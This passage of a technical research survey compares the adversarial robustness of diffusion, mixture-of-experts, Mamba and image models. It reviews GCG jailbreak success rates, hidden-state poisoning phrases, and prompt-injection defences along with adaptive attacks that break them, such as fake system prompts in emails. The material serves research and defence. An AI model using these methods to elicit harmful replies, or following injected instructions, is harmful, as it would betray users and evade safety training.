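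Suffixes optimised on the diffusion models degraded the autoregressive models by 0.12 to 0.15, less than suffixes optimised on the autoregressive models directly. So the search on the diffusion models probably found something useful, although a random suffix might do some of this damage too. Transferring suffixes from autoregressive to diffusion models would be more informative about the diffusion models, but only if the attack succeeded. *DiffuGuard* (2025), a study of safety in diffusion models, used GCG suffixes optimised on LLaMA-3-8B because no working version of GCG for diffusion models existed at the time. If such suffixes fail, the most likely reason is that the two models differ, as with the failed transfer attacks on k-winners-take-all.

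Yadav and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary noise, such as typing errors and shuffled words, under 32 conditions on each of three tasks. LLaDA lost a smaller share of its accuracy than LLaMA-3 in 88% to 91% of the conditions, but Dream lost a smaller share than Qwen2.5 in only 34% to 47%. LLaDA and Dream use the same decoding scheme, so this difference suggests that robustness to noise comes from the training data and the weights. Both diffusion models resisted the short suffixes, so a shared cause, such as the random masks, is more plausible for that result.

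### Harmful replies from LLaDA

Two other groups tried GCG for its usual purpose, making a model give harmful replies it would otherwise refuse. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5 on the 100 requests of the JailbreakBench test set. GCG succeeded on 16%, compared with about 50% for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. The researchers took the Llama figure from another paper, so the two numbers come from different experiments. They also forced LLaDA to fill in its blanks strictly from left to right so that GCG would apply, which is not how people normally run it.

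They offer a reason to think that some of the difference is real. In the replies they examined, compliant fragments sometimes appeared in the early steps and later steps replaced them with a refusal. To follow this process, they sampled many replies at each step and counted the share without a refusal phrase. Call this share $D_t$, where $t$ counts down to 0 at the final reply. Their hypothesis is that each step shrinks it:

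$$D_{t-1} \leq \alpha_t D_t, \quad 0 \leq \alpha_t < 1$$

If $D$ starts at 0.9 and every $\alpha_t$ is 0.9, then at most 11% of replies lack a refusal after 20 steps. This would be real robustness, because the bound applies to the model's final output and does not depend on gradients. But the inequality is an assumption, and checking for a list of refusal phrases is a crude test of safety. He and colleagues also found that the protection fails when a harmful request is placed in a certain kind of wider context.

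Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, tested attacks on 50 requests that LLaDA's base model had not answered harmfully. Adding a 20-token suffix rarely worked, even when the search started from a suffix optimised on an autoregressive model. Changing words in the request itself worked much better, although this can also change its meaning. The loss was again erratic, and in one run it jumped from about 25 to 117 and back to 27 as the search tried different swaps.

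The loss was also a poor guide to success. Only one of ten altered prompts listed for one request produced the harmful reply, and it had the third-worst loss. In the attack on the request's own words, the share of runs that found a working prompt at some point was 11 percentage points higher than the share that ended with one, because the search discarded some of the working prompts it found.

Neyroud and Corley's results also suggest that random masks don't fully explain why the suffix attacks failed. Averaging over fewer than the recommended 128 masks did not make the loss more volatile, although it should have if sampling noise were the main problem. Part of the problem may therefore be the objective, which scores how well the model restores a target reply from random gaps, while actual decoding starts from a reply that is all gaps. The attacks also had a small budget of at most 60 rounds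 with 16 to 64 candidates each, so their failure is weak evidence of robustness.

### An attack that fits the decoding

Unlike these studies, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, compared two forms of GCG on the same models, both with 20-token suffixes and 500 steps. One estimated the loss by sampling random masks. The other avoided random masks by using an objective fitted to the way these models decode. The fitted objective raised the success rate from about a fifth to more than half on LLaDA Instruct, and from about an eighth to about half on LLaDA 1.5. It also took roughly a twentieth of the time.

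The models' weights were the same in both runs, so the additional adversarial suffixes already existed and the standard attack missed them. The product formula for the success rate gives a rough estimate of how much the attack misses. If more than half of the requests on LLaDA Instruct have a working suffix, an attack that succeeds on a fifth of all requests finds a suffix for at most about a third of those that have one. For LLaDA 1.5 the figure is about a quarter.

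This is gradient masking in the report's sense. It resembles the stochastic kind that Athalye and colleagues described, except that the randomness comes from ordinary decoding rather than an added defence. The fitted attack's success rate on LLaDA 1.5 is about the same as the 50% that He and colleagues quote for Llama-3-8B. The two figures come from different set-ups, so they don't prove that the models are equally vulnerable, but they remove the main reason to think the diffusion model is safer.

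Attacks that use no gradients could reveal a real advantage for diffusion models, but the evidence conflicts. He et al. found that the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR did worse on diffusion models than on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On JailbreakBench, it succeeded on 18% of requests to LLaDA, compared with 15% with no attack. Yamabe and Sakuma report 44% for PAIR on LLaDA Instruct and 2% with no attack, on the same set of requests. The groups used different judges and decoding settings, and perhaps different versions of the attack. Because their results for LLaDA differ so much, neither can support a comparison with another model.

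Another result from He and colleagues suggests that some attacks fail because the model can't follow a complicated prompt, which may make a weak model look safe. On HarmBench, LLaDA gave harmful replies to 22% of plain requests but only 8% of requests under AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack in which a language model develops its own prompting strategies. The attack probably did worse than the plain requests because it confused LLaDA.

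Training changed the results much more clearly than the decoding scheme did. MMaDA, a diffusion model without safety training, gave harmful replies to about four in five requests with no attack. Yamabe and Sakuma then trained the models to return to a safe reply from a half-finished harmful one. On LLaDA Instruct, this cut the fitted attack's success rate from more than half to about a tenth, and PAIR's from 44% to 10%. PAIR does not need gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain its drop. A stronger rewriting attack, ReNeLLM, still succeeded 72% of the time, down from 93%. The researchers did not redesign the fitted attack for the retrained model.

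Standard GCG is therefore less able to find adversarial prompts for diffusion models at the budgets tested. For the LLaDA models, much of the difficulty comes from the attack's objective and its sampled gradients. The results do not establish whether a diffusion model has fewer adversarial prompts than an autoregressive model with the same data and safety training. It is also unclear whether the short suffixes that Yadav and colleagues tried on Dream and LLaDA failed for the same reason, because their study did not repeat the search with many masks per gradient or with a fitted objective.

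### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many large language models now use mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, so the model can hold far more weights than it uses for any one token.

The choice of experts is a jump, much like the choice of the largest values in a k-winners-take-all layer. Suppose expert 1 outputs $x$, expert 2 outputs $x + 5$, and the router switches from expert 1 to expert 2 when $x$ passes 1. At $x = 0.9$ the gradient is 1, which is correct for expert 1 but gives no hint that the output will leap by 5 just ahead. Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026), in *RouteHijack*, argue that this interruption makes GCG unstable on mixture-of-experts language models. Across seven such models, an attack that takes the routing into account succeeded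 3.2 times as often as an earlier optimisation-based attack. (Early-exit models, which stop at an intermediate layer when an input looks easy, make a similar all-or-nothing choice.)

Image classifiers show more clearly what the routing does. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a CIFAR-10 network from four experts and a router. They computed perturbations against the whole network, against the experts with the routing held fixed, and against the router with the experts' outputs held fixed, then ran each altered image through the complete network. The network's accuracy on unattacked images was 92.14%.

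| Part that the attack targeted | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 52.54% | 14.25% |
| Experts only | 3.11% | 2.95% |
| Router only | 54.67% | 55.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. The table also shows that ordinary PGD overestimated the complete network's robust accuracy by nearly 50 points. Its estimate was 52.54%, but 3.11% is an upper bound because all the perturbations obeyed the same limit. AutoAttack on the whole network gave an estimate about 11 points too high. Holding the routing fixed made the attack's optimization smoother, so it found inputs that ordinary PGD missed.

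This advantage does not hold for every network. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, AutoAttack against the whole network cut accuracy to 14.24%, while attacks on the experts alone left it at 26% to 29%. An evaluator therefore has to try each target and keep the lowest accuracy.

A mixture-of-experts network can still be more robust than an ordinary one. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analysed a smoothed version in which every expert runs and the router sets their weights. When two experts have equal weight, the jump between them adds a term to the bound on the network's sensitivity:

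$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\|(f_1(x) - f_2(x))(s_1 - s_2)\|$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the experts' outputs, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the weight vectors that the router uses to score the experts. If the two outputs are nearly equal wherever the router gives the experts nearly equal scores, the term is small and switching between the experts does little harm.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They compared an image transformer with a version that had 32 experts in every second feed-forward layer and used two per token. PGD often changed which experts ran, and a stronger attack, AutoPGD with 100 steps, changed up to about half of the choices in one layer. The mixture-of-experts model still had a lower error rate than the smaller ordinary model under both attacks, over a wide range of perturbation limits. But it already had a lower error rate on unattacked images (17.8% against 19.3%) and used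 about 40% more computation per image. An ordinary model large enough to match it needed about 44% more computation than the mixture-of-experts model.

Neither attack in that study held the routing fixed. The measured advantage is best treated as provisional, given the results Zhang and colleagues obtained on a different network.

### A weakness that comes with the design

Gradient attacks are only one way to test a new architecture, and a design can have a weakness that no older model shares. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, replace the transformer's attention, which lets every token look back at all earlier ones, with a running memory of fixed size. In simplified form, each Mamba layer updates that memory once per token:

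$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory after token $t$, $x_t$ is the layer's input for that token, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ control how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Both depend on the current token. This makes the model fast on long texts, and it also means that the text can make the layer forget. If the layer keeps 30% of some part of the memory at each of six successive tokens, 0.07% of it is left. Unlike a transformer, Mamba can't go back to the earlier text.

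*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tests whether short phrases can cause this. The model reads the abstract of a scientific paper, then a phrase, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally answers true-or-false questions about the first abstract. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The paper compares Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, so the two models differ mainly in architecture.

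Without a phrase, Mamba scored 0.242. Seven hand-written phrases lowered the score by 62% on average, and the drop was statistically significant for five of them. Pythia's score rose by 41% on average by the paper's count, but from only 0.033, which is close to guessing. Because a score that low can barely fall, Pythia was a poor control, so Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer with further training to follow instructions. It scored 1.000 without a phrase and never fell below 0.983 with one.

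Neither transformer is a good control, because Pythia could barely do the task and SmolLM3 did it easily. No instruction-trained Mamba model of similar size was available to compare with SmolLM3. The case for an architectural cause therefore rests more on the memory equation and on measurements inside the model than on the comparison with these transformers. Across the phrases, the size of one middle layer's output just after the phrase had a correlation of −0.97 with the loss of score.

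Adding attention layers gave partial protection. Jamba, a model with 52 billion weights in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers, kept a score of at least 0.992 under all seven phrases. The researchers then tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model is processing. Combining the injected instructions with similar phrases raised the average success rate on Jamba from 0.490 to 0.743. On a transformer with 8 billion weights, the rate rose less, from 0.403 to 0.510, and on one with 70 billion weights it fell.

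Automatic search had the same trouble with objectives as GCG had on LLaDA. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate phrases without using gradients, beat the earlier searches on its objective, the state of the memory in the first layer, but most of its phrases did less damage than the hand-written ones. With a different objective, it found a phrase that did more damage than six of the seven hand-written ones. Mamba-2, a later version of the design, at first seemed less affected, and some of the original phrases slightly raised its score. A search aimed at Mamba-2 itself then found phrases that cut its score to 0.

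## Separate input channels for instructions and data

Prompt injection, which the hand-written phrases made more effective on Jamba, also works on ordinary transformers. An attacker hides instructions in content such as an email, a web page or a file, and a model that follows them does what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked.

A standard language model processes the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside data such as an email as one sequence of tokens. A word has the same embedding whoever wrote it, and attention has no term for where a token came from. Developers often mark the boundaries with special tokens or a written explanation, but the model still has to infer each token's role from its surroundings, and an attacker can write text that imitates these markers. The software that assembles the prompt can usually identify the source of each piece of text,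 so several groups have changed the architecture to pass this information to the model. Their threat model assumes that the attacker can write anything in the email but can't change the label that identifies its source.

Two different designs are called "multi-stream". Hyper-connections keep several residual streams, which are internal vectors for each token, and an attacker's text enters all of them. Parallel token streams put text from different sources in separate sequences, such as one for the user's words and another for the model's reply. A network can have either without the other, and results for one are not evidence about the other.

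### ASIDE: rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave each token two possible embeddings, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. The software around the model labels each stretch of text, and the model looks up the usual embedding of each token. If the label is "data", the model then splits the embedding's coordinates into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

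$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$$

For example, (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 + 2 × (−5) + 5 × 2 = 0. The rotation is fixed and adds no weights, and the later layers keep their structure. Because the network was pretrained without rotated embeddings, the last step is to fine-tune it. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and replies, none of which contained attacks.

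The ASIDE paper compares ASIDE with ISE, an earlier design that adds a learned vector to the embeddings of data tokens, and with an ordinary model that had the same fine-tuning and used special tokens and a written explanation to mark the data. Its main measure, the separation score, tests how a model responds to an unrelated instruction placed in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores high if it carries out the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second.

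ASIDE had a higher separation score than the ordinary version of each of the six models. The gain ranged from 12.3 points on Llama 2 7B (68.7% to 81.0%) to 44.1 points on Mistral 7B. ISE did not consistently raise the score. The next table shows attack success rates on three sets of attacks. BIPIA attacks hide instructions in emails, web pages and other text, StruQ attacks add an instruction to print a certain word, and TensorTrust attacks are meant to make the model grant access without the secret code.

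| Model | BIPIA (text), ordinary → ASIDE | StruQ, ordinary → ASIDE | TensorTrust, ordinary → ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% → 4.8% | 44.3% → 43.7% | 55.2% → 45.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8% → 3.0% | 45.3% → 31.4% | 50.1% → 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6% → 4.1% | 43.3% → 41.3% | 49.9% → 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% → 14.5% | 60.3% → 34.7% | 56.7% → 44.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2% → 2.8% | 47.0% → 8.1% | 31.3% → 22.4% |
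| Mistral 7B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 33.4% → 9.6% | 28.2% → 27.0% |

ASIDE's effect varies a lot across models and tests. On StruQ, it made almost no difference to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the large drop for Qwen3 8B is uncertain because the ordinary model's attack success rate had a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs. On RuLES, which tests whether models keep to simple rules, attacks succeeded more often on the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B (78.4%) than on the ordinary one (66.0%). Usefulness mostly stayed about the same, except for Mistral 7B, which carried out 25.3% of the legitimate instructions in the separation test, down from 45.0%, although its score on a general test of reply quality rose slightly.

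Zverev and colleagues also trained a simple classifier at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With ASIDE, the classifier was perfect from the embeddings onward and stayed the most accurate in later layers. With ISE, it also started out perfect, but its accuracy fell in later layers to about that of the ordinary model. This may be why ISE's added vector did little to protect the model.

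### One token stream for each source

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang et al., 2026) went further and split the conversation into parallel sequences. At each step, the model reads one token from every input stream and writes one token, or a blank, in every output stream. Each stream numbers its positions from zero, and the model adds a learned vector to each embedding to identify the stream. A token at position $t$ can attend to all tokens at positions before $t$ in every stream. Much of the motivation was speed, since the model can think or answer while still reading.

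The streams are therefore labelled but not isolated from each other, and every token of the reply can attend to whatever the attacker has already written. Su and colleagues mention one-way connections and partly isolated streams as possible future designs.

The security tests used two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on about 48,000 examples that contained no attacks. One version of each model had separate streams for the system prompt, the user's input and the reply. The other had the same text joined into one stream. The attacks arrived in the user's stream. Gandalf, in the table below, is a set of 140 attempts to make a model reveal a password.

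| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ attack success | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| TensorTrust attack success | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf attack success | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| Prompts with every instruction followed | 44.4% | 43.6% | 39.6% | 49.7% |

Separate streams did not make the models less useful. However, the ten-point gain for Qwen3-4B under lenient scoring, shown in the last row, almost disappears under strict scoring (35.7% to 35.9%).

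Su and colleagues write that malicious tokens in a separate stream "structurally cannot override system-level instructions". Their results contradict this, because about 42% of the StruQ attacks still succeeded. Part of the drop in attack success may also have come from the training examples, which taught the models to begin replying before all the input had arrived. In this StruQ test the injected instruction came after the data, so a model that answers early may already have been well into its reply when the instruction reached it.

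The two papers can't be used to rank the designs because their baselines differed. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B followed 60.3% of the StruQ injections in the ASIDE tests and 76.0% in the other paper's tests.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Neither group ran gradient-based or adaptive attacks, and all their attacks came from fixed benchmarks. The closest to an adaptive attack was a StruQ variant that imitates the prompt template and makes the original task look finished. When the injection appeared both before and after the data, this variant succeeded about 84% of the time on the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B and 85% on the ordinary version.

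Testing a defence only with fixed attacks can badly underestimate what an attacker could do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, work through the prompt alone. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with delimiters, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. Success rose above 95% for both when Nasr and colleagues used a search in which a language model proposes changes to the injected text and a genetic algorithm selects among them. In a competition with over 500 participants, people also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on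 Prompt Sandwiching.

None of the 12 defences changed the network's architecture. Three relied on prompts, three on training, four on separate filters and two on information hidden from the attacker. The StruQ defence, which shares its name with the benchmark, was the most similar to ASIDE. It marks instructions and data with special tokens and trains the model to treat the two differently. An attacking model that learned from feedback succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, often by imitating a system prompt.

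ASIDE and Multi-Stream LLMs also need to be tested with attacks designed against them, because a list of old attacks doesn't show what an attacker could write after studying the new model. It is less certain that they would fail almost completely, as the 12 defences did. A fake system prompt inside an email would still have rotated embeddings under ASIDE, so imitation should be harder. But some of the successful attacks did not depend on imitation. One attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step required before the user's task, and another, on Data Sentinel, redefined the terms of the task. The model has to read the data to do its job, and labelling every token correctly does not by itself enable it to judge which claims in the data to believe.

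Nasr and colleagues also found that gradient-based attacks on language models are unreliable, and they recommend attacks that work on the text directly. A failed GCG run against ASIDE would therefore be weak evidence that ASIDE is robust, too.

### New information or a harder search?

The ASIDE paper responds to the suspicion of gradient masking by arguing that separation helps because it gives the model information it previously lacked, not because it makes the attacker's search harder. In an ordinary model, a token's embedding contains nothing about whether the token is an instruction or data. ASIDE makes this explicit from the first layer, so fine-tuning can teach the model a different function.

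An ordinary model computes its reply from the tokens alone, $f(\text{tokens})$. If an attacker can inject text that makes a prompt identical to one with a genuine instruction, the model must treat the two prompts the same way. A model with role labels computes $f(\text{tokens}, \text{roles})$ and can treat them differently. The labels help less if the software strips boundary tokens from untrusted text, because an ordinary model could then also infer each role reliably, and the labels would only make that information easier to use.

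Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with an instruction injected into the data and gave the injected tokens their instruction embeddings instead of the rotated ones. The ASIDE model carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often, even though its weights and the words in the prompts were the same. This is good evidence that the labels change what the model does.

Gradient masking can't explain the lower success rates on the benchmarks either, because the benchmark attacks are fixed and don't use the gradients of the model under test. Some prompts that worked against the ordinary model no longer work against the new one. However, the benchmarks contain only a tiny sample of the prompts an attacker could write, and fine-tuning may have removed some adversarial inputs while creating others.

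The rotation also leaves the gradient usable. If $R$ is the rotation and $g$ the gradient at the rotated embedding, the gradient at the original embedding is $R^{\top}g$, which has the same length as $g$. GCG can rank a candidate token with embedding $e_v$ by $g \cdot Re_v$, where a lower value predicts a lower loss. Software written for ordinary models might omit the rotation and use $g \cdot e_v$ by mistake. Suppose $R$ rotates by 90° counterclockwise, $g = (1, -2)$, and the candidates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The correct scores are −2 and −1, which rank the first token higher. Without the rotation, the scores are 1 and −2, which wrongly rank the second token higher.

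### A gradient attack on a model with source labels

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) ran gradient-based attacks on a related design in *Origin Is All You Need*. Like Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), their model adds a learned vector for the token's source to each token's embedding. It also adds a negative number to the attention score whenever a token in the user's request or the reply attends to an untrusted token. A value of −5 would cut the untrusted token's weight relative to other tokens by a factor of about 150.

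The attacks were GCG and NeuExe, which both use the model's weights to optimise the injected text. Each ran for 2,000 steps on versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Version of the model | GCG success | NeuExe success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.71% | 48.44% |
| Same fine-tuning, ordinary architecture | 3.19% | 19.69% |
| Same fine-tuning, new architecture | 1.44% | 1.56% |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for about 96% of the drop under GCG and 61% of the drop under NeuExe, so the architecture's contribution is clear only for NeuExe. Zhang and colleagues call both attacks adaptive, but they ran existing methods on their own model and did not report adapting them to the new attention rule.

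Reducing attention to untrusted text can produce genuine robustness, because an attacker can do little with text that barely affects the reply. It also makes the text less useful to the model. In the training data and the matching test set, only the injected instruction was labeled untrusted, and the surrounding document was labeled trusted. Software in real use would not know which sentence was the injection, so it would have to label a whole email untrusted. The model would then suppress both the attack and the parts the user wanted it to read.

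## Architecture combined with adversarial training in image models

In the source-label experiment, most of the robustness gain came from fine-tuning, and a smaller part came from the new architecture. The combined effect is clearer in image classifiers, because researchers have adversarially trained many architectures and tested them all with the same strong attacks. Without adversarial training, the choice of architecture has made little lasting difference to robustness, although tests with weak attacks have often suggested otherwise.

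### A winner under one gradient step

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compares VMamba, an image version of the Mamba design, with several other networks, including Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. All had ordinary training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step as large as the perturbation limit, the smallest VMamba (T) kept 42.9% accuracy and the smallest Swin kept 28.9%. The table compares these results with accuracy under PGD at much smaller limits.

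| Network | FGSM, limit 8 | PGD, limit 1 | PGD, limit 2 | PGD, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 42.9% | 24.0% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Swin-T | 28.9% | 12.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| VMamba-B (larger) | 51.2% | 33.1% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| Swin-B (larger) | 54.8% | 30.1% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.5% | 29.7% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

Twenty steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 8 cut nearly all the networks to about zero accuracy. At a limit of 4, a common choice for ImageNet, no network in the study kept even 1%. At a limit of 1, the smallest VMamba was 11 points ahead of the smallest Swin, so its nearest adversarial inputs may be slightly farther away. Among the larger versions, Swin did better than VMamba under FGSM.

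An older claim about residual connections had the same weakness. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested networks that label every pixel of an image. They built two designs on both VGG-16, a plain chain of layers, and the residual network ResNet-101. The residual versions kept more of their score under attack. The gap was clear with a single-step gradient attack but smaller with an iterative one, under which no network did well. The iterative attack took only ten steps with a perturbation limit of 8, and none of the networks was adversarially trained. Arnab and colleagues also found that transforming the input helped much less once the attack took the transformation into account.

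Later results do not support the idea that residual connections protect an ordinarily trained network. ResNet-50 scores close to zero in the table above, and PGD fooled Wu and colleagues' 152-layer residual network on almost every image. But a gap between chain-like networks and networks with skip connections reappears when both are adversarially trained.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training solves two problems, one inside the other:

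$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the version of a training image with the highest loss among the allowed versions $S(x)$. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on that version. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each image, updates the weights, and repeats with the next images. With ten attack steps, each weight update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. A common variant, TRADES, keeps a loss on the original images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions on the original and attacked versions differ.

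A robust network must classify a whole region around each image correctly, which takes a more complicated function than classifying the images alone. Suppose images have two pixels, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 1. Class A contains (0, 0) and (6, 3), and class B contains (3, 4). A straight line can separate these three points. But the attacker can change the A images to (1, 0) and (5, 4), and the B image to (4, 3), which lies on the line segment between the two altered A images. Any straight boundary that puts both altered A images on one side therefore puts the altered B image there too. A bent boundary can classify every allowed image correctly, because the three squares of allowed images don't overlap. A larger network can bend its boundary in more places, which is one reason capacity helps.

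Smooth activation functions should help for a different reason. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. If a tiny change to the image moves that input from −0.01 to 0.01, the unit starts to contribute to the gradient. With a smooth alternative such as softplus with a sharpness of 10, the slope would go from 0.475 to 0.525. The attack in the inner problem then has a steadier gradient to follow, and the weight updates vary less between similar attacked images.

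An architecture that is easy to attack helps adversarial training because the network learns from stronger attacks. Masked gradients weaken the attacks used in training, as happened with the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network.

### AutoAttack and the current leaders

AutoAttack has become the usual minimum test for a claimed gain. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and one using a ratio:

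$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

$z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 8, 5 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.5. If every score is 100 times larger, the loss is still −0.5, but the gradient of the ordinary loss would round to zero. A third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients.

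The result is still only an upper bound, so Croce and colleagues record the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any adaptive attack has found.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 RobustBench leaderboard entries published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was a WideResNet-94-16, a very wide convolutional network with residual connections, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 8. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scored 45.8% at the same limit under 20 steps of PGD. The most robust ImageNet model was Swin-L, a transformer, with 62.12% at a limit of 4. Both leading models also use MeanSparse, an operation that its developers add to a network's activations after adversarial training.

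These networks are more robust than ordinary models but less accurate on unattacked images. The CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel also compared the entries with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unattacked images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

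The 30-point rise since 2017 comes from a combination of better training, more data, larger networks and new designs, and the leaderboard doesn't show how much each contributed. Its entries are also not independent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) started with the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025 but excluded seven because they were variants of two networks already in the study or were built on their weights.

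### Moving capacity between stages

Controlled studies keep the training method fixed and change only the network. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five residual blocks each. They built all 125 networks with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage and trained them on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

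Networks with more weights were not reliably more robust. Among networks with about 20 million weights, accuracy under PGD differed by about 6 points depending on how the blocks were distributed across stages. The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and most had seven or nine in the earlier ones. The standard arrangement ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its width worked about as well as removing blocks and left a smaller network.

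Huang and colleagues explain this with the Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected layer with random weights, the upper bound on this constant grows in proportion to $\sqrt{h_{in}} + \sqrt{h_{out}}$, where $h_{in}$ and $h_{out}$ are the layer's input and output widths. Cutting both widths from 640 to 256 lowers this factor from about 51 to 32, and the factors of successive layers multiply. The network still needs enough capacity to fit the attacked images, and the experiments suggest that this capacity is better placed in the early stages. The explanation is plausible, but trained weights are not random. The study also measured sensitivity with PGD, so its measurements show only the largest change that PGD found.

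*RobArch* (2023) reached a similar arrangement for ResNet-50. Changing the number of blocks in the four stages from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 5, 8, 13 and 1 raised robustness.

Huang and colleagues measured the gain under AutoAttack by comparing an ordinary WideResNet with 66 million weights to a rearranged one with 68 million. They repeated the comparison with several forms of adversarial training, including one that used 500,000 extra images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares network sizes on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset whose images are smaller than ImageNet's.

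| Change | Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged stages | PGD | 49.2% → 50.0% | 0.9 |
| Rearranged stages | TRADES | 51.8% → 53.5% | 1.6 |
| Rearranged stages | MART, another variant | 51.2% → 52.5% | 1.3 |
| Rearranged stages | With extra images | 61.0% → 61.6% | 0.6 |
| Extra images, same network | TRADES → a method for extra images | 51.8% → 61.0% | 9.1 |
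| ResNet-18 → WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES, Tiny-ImageNet | 16.6% → 20.0% | 3.4 |
| VGG-11 → DenseNet-121 | PGD | 39.8% → 50.3% | 10.5 |

The gain from rearranging the stages holds under AutoAttack for every method, but it is small. In the first row, the gain is 2.3 points under 20-step PGD, more than twice the gain under AutoAttack. The choice of when to stop training mattered more. The ordinary WideResNet scored 49.2% at its best checkpoint and 46.1% at the end of training, because networks can start to overfit the attacked training images. Repeated runs in *Robust Alignment* had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a gain of 0.6 points in a single comparison could be partly due to chance.

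Extra images brought a much larger gain, although the training method changed as well. The last row shows that architecture can make as large a difference when the starting point is poor. VGG-11 is a plain chain of layers, while every layer in a block of DenseNet-121 receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block. DenseNet-121 has fewer weights (7 million against 9 million), so size does not explain its advantage. But it is also much deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its connections.

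*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) added a module that strengthens some activations and weakens others. The module raised the AutoAttack accuracy of WideResNet-34-10 with PGD training, TRADES and MART each, but modestly reduced accuracy on unattacked images.

### Searching for better connections

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, tested connections more directly with neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs. Training every candidate from scratch would have taken too much computation, so they adversarially trained one large network containing all the candidates, updating a randomly chosen part at each step. They then sampled 1,000 candidates, briefly trained each one further from the weights it inherited from the large network, and attacked it with PGD.

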